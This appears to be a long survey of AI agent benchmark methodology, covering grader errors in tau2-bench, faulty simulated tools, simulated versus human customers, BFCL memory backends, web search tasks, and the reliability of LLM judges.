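On tau2-bench, eight of the 11 errors were false negatives (correct runs marked as failed) and three were false positives (incorrect runs marked as passed). In one false negative, a customer asks the agent to cancel two flight reservations and state the total cost of any other upcoming flights. Two reservations remain, costing $402 and $306, and the agent reports a total of $708. The database is correct and all five expected actions match. But the grader fails the run because it searches the reply for "1628",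 a total that includes the reservations the customer wanted to cancel. The reference answer is wrong, so a more flexible text search would not have helped.

The paper lists this case under the retail domain, but the case is about flights and that domain covers products and orders. Either the sample included airline tasks or the example came from outside the sample, so the 9.8% may not describe the retail domain alone.

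In one of the false positives, a customer wants to return two orders, and the agent hands the conversation to a human without calling the return tool. The run passes because the reference state is an unchanged database, so an agent that did nothing would also have passed. The experts counted the run as a failure. Vaghasiya and colleagues do not explain why the database was supposed to stay unchanged. If the store's policy ruled out the returns, the handoff may have been reasonable, and the pass would be defensible.

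Vaghasiya's team designed its competing benchmark, Tool-Veritas, to check only the facts that matter to the request, such as whether the calendar now contains the event. A language model assesses qualities that a program cannot check, such as the clarity of the agent's confirmation, but it cannot overturn a failed check. Tool-Veritas also lets an agent correct a failed call after reading the error message, and records success on the first attempt separately from success after a correction.

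In a trial with 70 tasks and six models, the verdicts matched the experts' in 401 of 420 cases (95.5%). All 19 disagreements were false negatives. Vaghasiya and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with the 80% agreement on BFCL is not controlled, because the tasks and models were different. The designers of a new benchmark can also avoid requests with several acceptable outcomes, which are the hardest to grade. Running both kinds of grader on the same runs would show how much of the improvement comes from the grader.

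### Faults in the simulated tools

State-based scoring also assumes that the simulated tools work as described. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026) tested this assumption on 34 tools that are described as changing something. Nineteen came from tau2-bench, seven from AgentDojo (a security benchmark), five from MM-ToolSandbox (which tests tool use with images) and three from MedAgentBench (which simulates a hospital's patient records).

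For most of these tools, the researchers rewrote the description as an executable contract, a list of statements that a program can test. The program recorded the system's state before and after calling the tool, then checked whether the tool had violated the contract. MedAgentBench did not fit this set-up, so the researchers read its code by hand. They confirmed seven faults in tools and one in a grader.

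The most serious case is MedAgentBench. When an agent tries to add something to a patient's record, such as a drug order, the software checks that the request is in a readable format. It then replies "POST request accepted and executed successfully", but changes nothing. The benchmark's paper discloses this simplification, but the agent's instructions and tool descriptions do not. In all 150 tasks that call for a change, the grader judges the change from the transcript, though in 90 of them it also consults the live records for other purposes.

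A pass therefore means that the agent wrote a suitable request, but not that any record changed. The published success rates of twelve models on these tasks, which range from 0% to 71.33%, measure how often the models wrote suitable requests. A careful agent might even do worse, because if it read the record back to confirm the change, it would find the change missing and might send the request again.

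In tau2-bench, the fault is in `refuel_data`, a tool that adds mobile data to a customer's line. According to its description, the tool checks that the line is active, but the code for this check is switched off. When Bellibatlu and colleagues called the tool for a suspended line, it added 40 GB, created an $80 bill and reported success.

To test the grader, the researchers took the 1,120 tasks in the full telecom set whose reference path (the sequence of calls in the reference answer) uses this tool. They added a call that suspends the line before the data purchase and another that reactivates it afterwards. With the faulty tool, the purchase goes through even though the tool's description rules it out, and the grader passes all 1,120 runs. With the check restored, the tool refuses the purchase, the line never receives its data, and the grader fails all 1,120.

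However, the researchers built these paths to trigger the fault, and 1,120 is only the number of tasks that use the tool. In every original reference path, the line is active when the agent buys data, so the missing check makes no difference. Nobody has measured how often a real agent tries to add data to a suspended line during the test. The experiment shows that the grader can reward the fault, but it gives no reason to revise any published tau2-bench score.

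A fault in the airline domain leaves the score unaffected for a different reason. The tool that cancels a reservation never releases the seats, as a real airline would, which a programmer acknowledged in a code comment. But the grader produces the expected database by running the reference calls through the same tool, so the seats stay occupied in both databases and an agent that cancels the right booking still passes.

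The researchers chose two of the four benchmarks because they already knew of faults in them, and they found most of the problems by reading the code carefully before running the automated checker. The results therefore do not show how common such faults are. AgentDojo is the only benchmark for which the researchers went on to cover every state-changing tool that their selection rule identified. At least five of those 25 tools did not match their descriptions. The true number may be higher, since the checker missed most of the faults that the researchers planted to test it.

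### An automated audit with a cleaner result

Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion about tau2-bench in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*. They had an AI agent inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks for unclear instructions, unsuitable environments and unfair grading. It reported a major problem in 25.7% of all tasks and in 20.6% of those involving agents and tool use. In the 114 telecom tasks from tau2-bench, it found no major problems and five minor ones.

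The two results are compatible because the audits checked for different problems. The automated auditor read the task files without running anything, and checked whether a competent person could work out what the task required and whether the tests would accept a correct solution. The telecom tasks should do well by that standard, since a program has already confirmed that each can be solved. The switched-off check in `refuel_data` matters only if an agent departs from the reference path in a particular way. It does not make any task unclear or unsolvable, so an audit of the instructions and tests would be unlikely to reveal it.

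The automated audit also makes mistakes. People reviewed 56 of the major problems it reported across 12 benchmarks and fully confirmed 73%, or 91% counting partial matches. In a separate test on a benchmark of command-line tasks, it found 14 of 21 problems that the maintainers had independently fixed, even though it could also read records of agents' attempts there. A clean result therefore makes a serious fault less likely but does not rule one out. The audit did not cover BFCL or tau2-bench's retail and airline domains, so it does not cast doubt on the errors that Vaghasiya's experts found.

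### Simulated customers compared with people

The model playing the customer can also cause a run to fail through no fault of the agent. Barres and colleagues had annotators review 200 tau2-bench conversations in which GPT-4.1 played both the agent and the customer. The simulated customer made at least one error, such as departing from its instructions, in 47% of airline conversations, 40% of retail conversations and 16% of telecom conversations. Most of the errors were harmless, but some made the task impossible to complete, in 13% of airline conversations, 12% of retail conversations and 6% of telecom conversations.

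Barres and colleagues credit the simulated customer's lower error rate in telecom to the tools it is given. A customer model that has to read the signal strength from a simulated phone has less opportunity to invent it. The agent's score may not reveal the errors that remain. *UserProxyBench* (2026), which separately grades how well the simulated customer follows its instructions, found that the customer's most common failure hardly shows in the agent's results.

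A different customer model can change the agent's score even if the agent stays the same. Seshadri's team ran a GPT-4o agent on all 115 retail tasks from tau-bench with four different customers:

| Model playing the customer | Agent's success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 67.0% |
| GPT-4o | 67.8% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 71.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.9% |

The difference of nearly nine points between the two Claude models could reorder many leaderboards, so two tau-bench scores are comparable only if the same model simulated the customer in both.

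The team then replaced the customer model with people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Each participant attempted four tasks from a set of 18 that the researchers had chosen to range evenly from tasks the agent never completed with a simulated customer to tasks it always completed. Because of this selection, the agent averaged 50% on the set with simulated customers. It averaged 45.2% with the American participants.

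The difference in averages is small, but the differences within groups of tasks are larger. The agent succeeded with people 30.8% of the time on tasks it had never completed with a simulated customer, and only 39.0% of the time on tasks it had completed in 60% of simulated runs. Part of this pattern may be chance, because the researchers sorted the tasks by only five simulated runs each. An agent that fails a task five times in a row will often do better on further attempts, whoever plays the customer.

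The agent's success rate also varied by dialect, from 50.6% of conversations with speakers of Standard American English to 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education and experience with AI. It was largest among participants aged 55 and over (52.1% against 33.4%), though only 22 people in that age group spoke African American Vernacular English. A test with a single simulated customer cannot measure such differences between groups. Because the researchers recruited similar numbers of speakers of each dialect, the overall success rate of 45.2% is not an estimate for the American population.

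In a larger comparison, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) recruited 451 people to play the customer across all 165 tau-bench tasks, with three people per task, and compared them with 31 language models in the same role. The agent was always GPT-5.2. Its success rate was 63.6% with people, higher with most of the general-purpose models (up to 77.8%), and below 63.6% with four models trained specifically to imitate people. Zhou's team attributes the lower rates to those four models' difficulty in following the instructions, not to greater realism.

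Most simulated customers are easier to serve than people, probably because they communicate differently. People wrote short messages in 29.0% of their turns, compared with 1.0% for GPT-4o, and were polite in 15.3%, compared with 49.0% for GPT-4o. A person may also say only that they need help with a return, whereas simulated customers tend to supply names, email addresses and order numbers all at once. This leaves the agent with less to find out and fewer chances to act on a wrong assumption. When Zhou and colleagues instructed one model to behave more like the people in their study, some of its habits improved, but its overall resemblance to people declined.

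Conversations with people also fail for different reasons than conversations with simulated customers. Seshadri's team examined 45 failed conversations of each kind. With simulated customers, the agent was responsible for 48.9% of the failures and the customer for 40.0%. With people, the agent was responsible for 24.5% and the customer for 62.2%. A developer who studies only simulated failures will concentrate on the agent's mistakes, and may neglect what the agent should do when a customer misreads a question or forgets half of a request, even though those failures also matter to the company.

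Zhou and colleagues also asked the participants whether the agent had completed the task. They judged 70.6% of the grader's failed runs successful, and 33% of its passed runs unsuccessful or only partly successful. This is far more disagreement than Vaghasiya's experts found on tau2-bench, but the participants saw only the conversation, while the experts also saw the database and every call. A customer may be pleased with a refund that breaks the company's rules, or annoyed by a correct refusal. The participants' answers are therefore good evidence about satisfaction but weaker evidence that the grader was wrong.

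In both comparisons with people, the participants were acting out someone else's problem. Seshadri's study covered only 18 tasks, and each study measured success with people for only one agent. The evidence therefore shows that simulated customers change scores, usually raising them, but not whether they change which of two agents scores higher. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing agents on the full benchmark with simulated customers, repeating a smaller set of easy and hard tasks with people, and reporting whether the ranking stays the same.

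## Memory tasks built on lookup, retrieval and summarisation

BFCL's memory tasks test whether an agent can store facts from a conversation and find them after the conversation is no longer in the model's input. A personal assistant often needs to do this, because the user may refer to something said weeks ago. In the multi-turn tasks, the agent can still look back at everything the customer has said.

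Each task has two phases. The agent first goes through a series of conversations with a user, during which it can save notes to a memory backend, a store that outlasts the conversation. It then answers a question about those conversations without being able to reread them. *Agentic Qwen* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training small models to use tools, describes a snapshot of the store as replacing the chat history. The agent therefore has to decide what to keep before it knows the question.

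BFCL runs the tasks with three backends. A key-value store files each note under a name, a vector store finds notes by similarity of meaning, and a recursive summary is a single text that the agent keeps revising. EvalScope lists 155 items for each backend, and the prompts in the three sets have the same average (646.46 characters), minimum and maximum length. By contrast, even the base and long-context variants of the multi-turn tasks differ slightly in average length. *PORA* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on when an agent should reason longer before acting, ran all three sets and reports that each has five conversation histories, with 30, 25, 25, 25 and 50 questions. The three sets are therefore almost certainly the same 155 questions, asked once per backend.

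Reusing the questions makes the backends easy to compare, since a model that does worse with one backend can't have had harder questions. However, many questions share a history, so an agent that mistakenly empties its store while reading the largest history may fail 50 questions because of one error. This adds to the ordinary sampling error of a small test.

### One fact in three stores

In an invented example, a user planning a school trip mentions that her daughter Mira can't eat cashews but that peanuts are fine. Several conversations later, she asks which nut to leave out of her daughter's lunch, and the correct answer is cashews.

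With the key-value store, the agent can put this fact in either of two places. *Critical-State RL* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the agent's instructions, which describe a small core memory that is always in the model's context and a much larger archival memory outside it. In Yan and colleagues' prompt, the core memory has seven slots of 300 characters each, and the archive has 50 slots of up to 2,000 characters each.

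The agent might call `core_memory_add` with the key `mira_allergy` and the value "cashews; peanuts are fine". If all seven slots are taken, the tool returns the error "Core memory is full. Please clear some entries." The agent then has to delete a less useful note or put the new one in the archive. If it repeats the failed call and moves on, the allergy is never recorded. Emptying the core memory would make room but also delete every fact already stored there.

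When the user asks her question, a note in core memory is already in the model's context, so no call is needed. A note in the archive takes at least one call. The agent can list the keys and look up the right one, but the user mentioned only "her daughter", so the agent has to work out that she means Mira. If the agent filed the note under `school_trip_2`, it may never open it.

A vector store removes the need for a good key. It converts each note into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a search returns the notes whose vectors are closest to the query's. A search for "daughter's nut allergy" can find a note that mentions only Mira and cashews. But the closest note may not be the right one. A note about peanut butter at Mira's birthday party might rank higher, and the agent would have to detect that it doesn't answer the question and search again.

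With the recursive summary, the agent keeps one text of up to 10,000 characters, revises it as the conversations go on, and has all of it in context when the question comes. It has no archive or search. Revising the text can remove details the agent needs later. As the text approaches its limit, "can't eat cashews, peanuts are fine" may be shortened to "has a nut allergy". The shorter version is true, but an agent that relies on it may well answer "peanuts" when asked which nut the user can't eat, and it can't recover the missing detail because the original conversation is gone.

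| Backend | Size limit | In context when the question arrives | Needs a call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key-value | 7 core notes of 300 characters, 50 archived notes of 2,000 | Core notes | Archived notes, found by key |
| Vector | 7 core notes of 300 characters, 50 archived notes of 2,000 | Core notes | Archived notes, found by similarity |
| Recursive summary | 10,000 characters | The whole summary | Nothing |

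A full core memory holds 2,100 characters, while an agent with a summary can have almost five times as much text in context without making a call. The archive can hold ten times as much as the summary, but only an agent that searches well benefits from it. The backends therefore differ both in how much text the model has in context and in how it searches.

### Marking the answers

The BFCL software marks each of the agent's final answers as valid or invalid, and the score is the percentage that are valid. Chen and colleagues point out that this evaluates the whole process, from storing information to answering. The software doesn't check the agent's notes, so an agent that never saved someone's allergy gets the same mark as one that saved it but couldn't find it.

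The documentation for Gorilla's *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* software explains how to generate answers and run the evaluation but doesn't give the rule for matching a memory answer to the reference. Yan and colleagues don't give it either, and mention only the software's official verdict. Such details can matter a lot, as the single-turn tasks showed. Without the rule, a reader can't tell how many failures are differences of wording, such as "cashew nuts" where the reference has "cashews".

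An agent that admits it doesn't know which nut Mira must avoid also scores the same as one that confidently and wrongly says peanuts. The parent packing the lunch would much prefer the first agent, because she would know to check with someone else.

### Scores by backend

*QwenLong-L1.5* (2025), a report on training a model to reason over long texts, gives scores for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507, an open model from Alibaba. The Alibaba model scored 10.97% with the key-value store, 16.13% with the vector store and 41.94% with the summary. These scores correspond to 17, 25 and 65 correct answers on what appear to be the same 155 questions.

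The table shows this model and three others before and after extra training. The training had a different aim in each case.

| Model | Aim of the training | Key-value | Vector | Summary | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507 | Reasoning over long texts | 11.0 → 16.8 | 16.1 → 16.8 | 41.9 → 40.0 | *QwenLong-L1.5* |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | General reasoning and tool use | 11.6 → 18.1 | 17.4 → 17.4 | 23.2 → 48.4 | Lyu and colleagues |
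| xLAM | Storing a note when memory is full | 11.5 → 41.9 | 43.4 → 45.2 | 48.8 → 64.5 | Chen and colleagues |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | Storing and retrieving notes | 36.8 → 47.1 | 28.4 → 56.8 | 49.0 → 54.2 | Chen and colleagues |

Before training, all four models did best with the summary, but by widely varying margins. For xLAM, a tool-using model from Salesforce, the vector store was almost as good as the summary, and only the key-value store was far behind.

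The Thinking version of Qwen3-30B reasons at length before it responds, and the Instruct version does not. The two scored almost the same using the key-value store (17 and 18 correct) and the vector store (25 and 27), but with the summary the Thinking version got 65 right and the Instruct version only 36. Reasoning may help a model write a good summary, or use one that is already in view, without helping it find a note in an archive. The scores come from two research teams, so differences in set-up may account for part of the gap, though a large difference would probably have affected the other two backends as well.

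### Is memory one skill?

A gap of 31 points between backends could arise even if they all measure the same memory skill, because the key-value store may be a harder test of it, just as mental arithmetic is harder with long numbers. In that case, a model that does better than another with one backend should usually do better with the others, and training that improves the skill should raise all three scores.

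Which model scores higher can depend on the memory backend. Lyu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model that answered 39 questions correctly with the vector store, compared with 24 for Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct, a model almost thirty times its size. With the summary, the larger model answered 73 correctly and the smaller one 52. A buyer choosing between the two would have to know which backend the product will use. The averages over the three backends don't show this difference, because they are close, at 24.1% for the small model and 25.6% for the large one.

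The effects of training were just as uneven. General training in reasoning and tool use more than doubled one model's summary score and left its vector score unchanged. Training xLAM to store notes when memory is full added 30 points with the key-value store and 2 with the vector store. For Gemma, training on both storing and retrieving helped most with the vector store. These results give little reason to expect that a gain with one backend will carry over to another. Because the starting models and methods also differed, the table can't show that each kind of training always favours the same backend.

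*QwenLong-L1.5* interprets its results more optimistically, taking the 5.8-point improvement with the key-value store as a sign that skills learned from long documents transfer to managing an agent's memory. Across all three types of memory, however, the model gained only seven questions out of 465: it gained nine with the key-value store and one with the vector store, and lost three with the summary. The same training raised the model's score on LongMemEval, a test of recalling information from long dialogues, from 60.8% to 76.4%, a much larger improvement than on BFCL's memory tasks.

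### The agent around the model

Some of the gap between backends also depends on how developers build the agent. Yan and colleagues ran the same model, Google's Gemma 4 31B, in several agents that differ in how they plan, search and decide how much to reason. Each agent went through the earlier conversations before answering the 155 questions.

| Agent using Gemma 4 31B | Key-value | Vector | Summary |
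|---|---|---|---|
| Plan and Budget | 18.1% | 16.1% | 58.7% |
| DORA | 30.3% | 29.0% | 28.4% |
| BATS | 36.1% | 39.4% | 63.9% |
| LATS | 44.5% | 49.7% | 60.0% |
| PORA's agent, always reasoning briefly | 74.2% | 71.0% | 79.4% |
| PORA | 77.4% | 81.3% | 81.3% |

Like Qwen3-30B, the Plan and Budget agent scores low on the two searchable stores and far higher on the summary. In the PORA agent, the same model does almost equally well with all three. A low key-value score therefore doesn't prove that a model can't use a key-value store.

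PORA's main idea is a small controller that decides before each step whether the model should reason briefly or at length. But most of PORA's advantage over rival methods must come from the rest of the agent, since the same agent scored between 71% and 79% when it always reasoned briefly. The way it writes notes may help, as it keeps explicit records in the key-value store and organises its vector notes by topic. Yan's team didn't test these features separately. The team also ran the rival methods itself, and methods designed for other purposes may not have been at their best on memory tasks.

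Every model on the official leaderboard uses the same harness, so these differences don't make comparisons between models unfair, but they limit what a company can infer about its own product. An agent with well-designed note-taking rules might score far higher than its model does on the leaderboard, and changing those rules could matter more than changing the model.

### Separating storing from retrieving

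To answer the question about Mira, the agent had to recognise that the allergy was worth keeping and record it without dropping the detail. Later it had to think of a suitable query, pick out the right note from the results, and state the answer. Leaving aside lucky guesses, the chance of success is a product:

$$P(\text{correct}) = P(\text{stored}) \times P(\text{found} \mid \text{stored}) \times P(\text{answered} \mid \text{found}).$$

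BFCL can give the same score to agents that need different improvements. A hypothetical agent that stores 80% of the needed facts, finds half of those and answers correctly from 90% of what it finds will score 36%. Another that stores only 40% of the facts but finds all of them will also score 36% if it answers with the same accuracy. The first agent needs better search, while the second needs to store more of the facts.

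A few extra runs on the same questions would tell them apart:

- With the full conversations in context, the agent needs neither notes nor a search. A low score here would mean that the questions are hard, the conversations are too long for the model, or the grader rejects good answers.
- With a store that someone has filled in advance with correct notes, the agent only has to search and answer. The difference from its normal score shows how much it loses when it writes its own notes.
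- With the one correct note in context, only the final step remains.
- With an empty store, any correct answer is a guess.

A researcher could inspect the agent's store after the first phase to see whether it still contains the fact. To tell a poor query from a poor search method, the researcher could also run a well-written query on the same store. If that query finds the note and the agent's query didn't, the agent's query caused the failure.

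The xLAM experiment is the closest thing to such a control in the published work on BFCL, because Chen and colleagues trained the model on a single decision. The training examples begin just after the store has rejected a note for lack of space. They rewarded the model for removing an entry that was safe to delete before adding the new one, and for keeping the important words of the fact. They penalised it for trying to add the note without making room, and more heavily for wiping the memory. The key-value score rose from 11.5% to 41.9%, which suggests that many of the original failures happened before the agent saw a question.

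That conclusion needs some caution. Training on one decision changes the weights the model uses for every other decision, so its searching may have improved too. The training examples contained the same instruction and error messages as BFCL, so part of the gain could come from familiarity with them. The score after training comes from a single run of a selected version of the model, whereas the starting score is an average of ten runs. Still, random variation is unlikely to explain a rise of 30 points.

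To reward good notes, Chen's team had GPT-4o extract two to five essential terms from each fact, then used a program to look for those terms in what the model stored. The terms include negations, such as the "not" in "not married". The team traces one failed answer to a note that had lost its negation, an error that no search method could repair later. Running the same check on the stores that agents build during the benchmark would give a rough score for storing alone. It would miss some faults, since a note can contain both "cashews" and "peanuts" but mix them up.

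Some tests other than BFCL include parts of these controls. *IFCMemoryBench* (2026), which tests agents that answer questions about digital models of buildings, changes only the agent's memory. In one version, the agent searches a vector store. In another, it uses the same search tool on a graph of facts, so the tool's interface can't explain a difference between the two. In a third, a separate agent condenses the earlier sessions into a file, which the software puts directly in the answering agent's prompt. This removes the search but also changes how the notes are written, so comparing the file with the vector store can't separate the effects of storage and retrieval. BFCL's comparison of the summary with the other two backends has the same problem.

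*Benchmark information* describes a memory benchmark from Letta, a company that builds agents with long-term memory. The benchmark's questions are about fictional facts, so a model can't answer them from what it learned in training. The tasks cover reading, writing and updating notes, both in the model's context and outside it.

### What a store reveals about its contents

When the user asks about her daughter's lunch and no core note mentions nuts, the agent doesn't know whether the archive holds anything useful. A table of contents for the store could help. *Knowing the Store* (Mullick and Tüzün, 2026) tested how much such a table helps with the related problem of judging, before retrieving anything, whether the store holds information that is no longer valid.

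The test pairs each of its 148 questions with three versions of the same memory store. In one question, a user asks what to expect on her next trip to Carnival in Brazil. The trip is still planned in one version, cancelled in another and absent from the third. Besides the question, the language models saw only how many records were current, replaced, cancelled or expired, and a list of record labels such as `trip_plan`, without the records' contents. The models then estimated the probability that the store held an outdated record relevant to the question. Because the question was the same each time, the models could not use its wording to tell the versions apart.

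Mullick and Tüzün measured how often a model gave a higher probability to a case with such a record than to one without, where guessing would score 0.50. When the table of contents listed the facts that a newer value had replaced, but gave only the number of cancelled and expired ones, Anthropic's small model Haiku 4.5 scored 0.76 and its larger Opus 5 scored 0.84. When the table listed all of them, Haiku scored 0.88, higher than Opus with the sparser table, and Opus scored 0.91. A simple program that only compared the question with the listed names, without a language model, improved from 0.77 to 0.88.

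The stronger models had an advantage when the information was harder to use. They could draw conclusions from a change in the number of cancelled records, which the smaller models ignored. When the researchers padded the list of replaced facts to 60 names, the name-matching program's score fell from 0.92 to 0.74. Two of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models lost no more than 0.07, but Opus 5's score fell along with the program's.

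Real memory software often supplies less information than these specially written tables. On a larger set of questions, Haiku's score fell from 0.82 to 0.71, and GPT-4.1 mini's from 0.73 to 0.60, when the models had to rely on what one memory system, FR-Bank, records about its own contents. The study used synthetic stores rather than BFCL's backends, and it measured only the models' judgement, not whether better judgement leads to better answers. Still, it gives a further reason not to treat a memory score as a property of the model alone. An agent with BFCL's key-value store can list its keys as a table of contents, but the list is only as informative as the names the agent chose when it wrote the notes.

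### Facts that change

Outdated records are a practical problem because people's circumstances change. If Mira's doctor finds that she can eat cashews after all, the agent should replace the old note. An agent that keeps both notes may retrieve either one, and an agent that only adds to its summary may introduce a contradiction.

In BFCL's memory tasks, the agent is told to keep its notes up to date. But the published results give one percentage per backend, with no separate figure for facts that changed during the conversations. A good score is therefore weak evidence that an agent will discard outdated facts, such as a cancelled plan or an old address.

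Other benchmarks suggest that this ability should be scored separately. Mullick and Tüzün cite results from MemoryAgentBench, which includes questions that require an agent to combine several facts and resolve conflicts between them. No memory system answered more than 7% of these questions correctly, and the best model that read the long text directly answered 28%. The models that read the text directly didn't have to store or search for anything and still failed most of the questions, so the difficulty lies partly in the reasoning.

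Deleting or hiding old records doesn't fully solve the problem either. FR-Bank's standard settings hide cancelled and outdated records from searches, and in its own evaluation with those settings, the pass rate was 5% on questions about things the user had retracted. If the record of a cancelled trip is hidden, the agent can't tell the user that she cancelled it.

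## Web search tasks, live tool servers and language-model judges

BFCL's simulated services and memory stores are the same on every run, but its web search tasks are less predictable because the agent has to find answers on the open internet. Patil and colleagues introduced these tasks as a test of whether an agent can reason over several linked facts and recover from errors.

A typical question takes two to four lookups. EvalScope lists 100 questions with text snippets in the search results and 100 without. As with the memory tasks, the matching prompt lengths suggest that both sets contain the same questions. The agent may find the answer in a snippet, but when there are none it has to choose a promising page and read it. On a set of 100 questions, a score of 50% has a 95% margin of error of about ten percentage points either way.

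### Four lookups for one number

One question asks how many games an NFL team won in 2024, and identifies the team only as the one from the birthplace of that year's Super Bowl halftime performer. BFCL's reference data breaks the question into steps:

1. The performer at the 2024 halftime show was Usher.
2. Usher's birthplace is Dallas, Texas.
3. The NFL team in Dallas is the Cowboys.
4. The Cowboys won seven games in 2024.

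The accepted answers are "7" and "seven", and the grade depends only on the final answer, so an agent could pass without a sound search. All four facts were public by early 2025, so a model trained later may answer from its training data. Running the questions with the search tool switched off would show how often this happens. The reference answers are also online, so an agent might find them while searching.

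Errors can cancel out too. Usher is closely associated with Atlanta, and an agent that assumes he was born there will look up the Atlanta Falcons, who won eight games in the 2024 season. But if it also opens the page for the 2023 season by mistake, it will find seven wins and pass.

A careful agent can also fail. The Cowboys won a game on 7 January 2024, at the end of the previous season, so an agent that counts their 2024 wins by calendar year rather than by season will answer eight. Websites may also block automated visitors or change their pages. Trying another source is part of the skill the test is meant to measure, but a site may be down during one model's run and working during another's.

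Some reference answers are doubtful. One question asks for the release date of the AI model with the best result on ARC-AGI, a reasoning test, as of January 2025. The reference steps identify the model as OpenAI's o3, then switch to the smaller o3-mini and give its release date, 31 January 2025. OpenAI released o3 itself in April, so an agent that answers the question as written will be marked wrong.

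Other answers can go out of date. Several questions specify "as of April 2025", but one asks for the current mayor of Tokyo (indirectly, through a video-game studio), and its answer will be wrong once the city elects someone else. *InfoDeepSeek* (2025), a benchmark of 245 search questions, tries to prevent this by requiring every question to have a clear, unique answer that stays the same over time. But a model can memorise a fact that never changes. A question about today's news avoids this problem, but nobody can write its reference answer in advance.

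### Large collections of tools

An agent might also use live services other than web search. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a server is a program that gives the agent a group of related tools, such as tools for reading and editing spreadsheets, along with their schemas. Some servers work on local files, while others pass requests to an online service. *LiveMCPBench* (Mo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 10,000 available servers.

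LiveMCPBench has 95 everyday tasks, 70 servers and 527 tools. Three computer science students proposed 300 tasks and completed them with the tools. Three others checked the tasks and removed duplicates and weak ones. In one task, the agent has to produce a well-formatted PDF report, including a word cloud, on current trends in WeChat Reading, a Chinese e-book service.

The agent describes the kind of tool it needs, and a separate search program returns the five closest matches rather than all 527 schemas, so the score partly measures that program. When Mo's team had it return only one tool, the success rate of Claude Sonnet 4, the best model tested, fell from 78.95% to 64.21%. Half of the failures they examined in two Claude models occurred because the search program missed a suitable tool. For example, when the agent wanted to convert a video to MP3, the program could miss a YouTube downloader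 because it was described as extracting audio tracks. A company that gives its agent a dozen tools directly won't have this problem.

*MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Hertzberg and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent between 10 and 25 tools directly, including some that look relevant but aren't needed. It has 1,000 tasks, 36 servers and 220 tools, and most tasks take three to six calls. Bandi and colleagues used a language model to diagnose the failures of 20 models and found that nearly two thirds were reasoning errors, such as stopping too early or combining results wrongly, rather than faulty tool calls. Both benchmarks use MCP, but a model's score on one is a poor guide to its score on the other, because LiveMCPBench depends much more on finding tools and MCP-Atlas on collecting and combining information.

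### Grading with a language model

Mo and colleagues chose a language model as the grader, or LLM judge, for two reasons. A summary of today's news has no fixed reference answer, and several search tools may do the same job, so grading against a list of correct calls would fail good runs. A program can check answers about some changing facts by looking up the current value, as MCP-Universe does. But Bandi and colleagues argue that such checks take so much work to write that benchmarks that use them have stayed below 250 tasks. Even with an LLM judge, each MCP-Atlas task took an average of 4.6 hours of expert work.

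Vaghasiya and colleagues, whose audit also covered BFCL and tau2-bench, ran LiveMCPBench with the default grader in a software package called OpenBench. This grader calls a model twice for each task:

- **Generating the criteria.** The model receives only the text of the task and lists its key points, meaning the requirements that a successful run must meet. For the WeChat task, one such list has five points: generate a PDF, give it the right title, save it in the right folder, summarise current trends and include a word cloud.
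- **Judging the run.** The model receives the key points, the agent's tool calls and its final response, and returns a verdict of success or failure.

The generated criteria can differ from one evaluation to the next. The list above leaves out the request for a "well-formatted" report. If another list included it, the judge might fail a plain report that it would otherwise pass.

Mo's team had planned to use key points that people had checked, but OpenBench uses the human version only if the model fails to generate a list. Human lists can also include unnecessary steps. The one for the WeChat task includes creating a Word document and converting it to PDF, although the user asked only for a PDF. A judge that applied the list literally would fail an agent that produced the PDF directly.

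Because the judge can see the tool calls, it can check where an agent got its information, which BFCL's search grader can't do. Mo and colleagues instruct the judge to fail an agent that relies on its own memory instead of a tool. However, the judge reads only a record of the run and doesn't open the folder to confirm that the report is there. The method therefore assumes that the tools worked as described and that their responses were accurate, which was not always true of the simulated tools in other benchmarks.

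MCP-Atlas uses fixed criteria. In one task, a user wants the abstract of a 2024 paper by Jane Castleman on advertising controls, along with the start date and locality of the company's most engaging campaign. The reference answer has five claims, which cover the paper's title, its abstract, a three-way tie between campaigns, their start dates and their localities. The judge scores each claim separately as 1, 0.5 or 0, and the agent passes if the average is at least 0.75.

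Scale AI, the company behind MCP-Atlas, reports that the model GLM 4.5 found the paper but not the campaigns, scored 2/5 (0.4) and failed. But an agent that got everything right except the start dates would score 0.8 and pass, even though the user had asked for a date. When Bandi and colleagues raised the pass mark to 0.90, GPT-5.4's pass rate fell from 70.6% to 48.9%. The instructions also tell the judge to accept numbers within 5% of the correct value, which is reasonable for a population estimate but not for an invoice.

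| Benchmark | Basis for the verdict | Grader receives the tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| BFCL web search | Short list of accepted answers | No |
| LiveMCPBench in OpenBench | Key points generated for each evaluation | Yes |
| MCP-Atlas | Fixed claims, judged one at a time | No |

### Do the judges agree with people?

Mo and colleagues tested their judge by having people assess runs of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. DeepSeek-V3, the judge they recommend, agreed with the human assessors on 81.05% of Sonnet's runs and on 78.95% of the two models' runs combined.

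These agreement rates are less impressive than they look, because most of the runs were successful. The published accuracy figures imply that people passed 67 of Sonnet's 95 runs, so a judge that passed every run would have agreed with them 70.5% of the time. The DeepSeek-V3 judge passed 75, including 13 of the 28 that people had failed. For Opus, people passed 63 runs and the judge passed 67. The judge therefore put Sonnet 8.4 percentage points ahead of Opus, twice the 4.2-point lead that people gave it.

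In 45% of the disagreements, the agent had wrongly assumed that it had finished the task or had access to some information, and this misled the judge. In one case, the agent created the required file without obtaining the information that belonged in it, and the judge passed the run because the file existed.

Mo's team also had a second judge, Qwen2.5-72B, assess the same runs. The ranking of the 12 models hardly changed. Sonnet's score fell by about one point, but GPT-4.1 mini's fell from 44.21% to 31.58%. The choice of judge may therefore matter much more for estimating how often an agent fails than for finding the best model.

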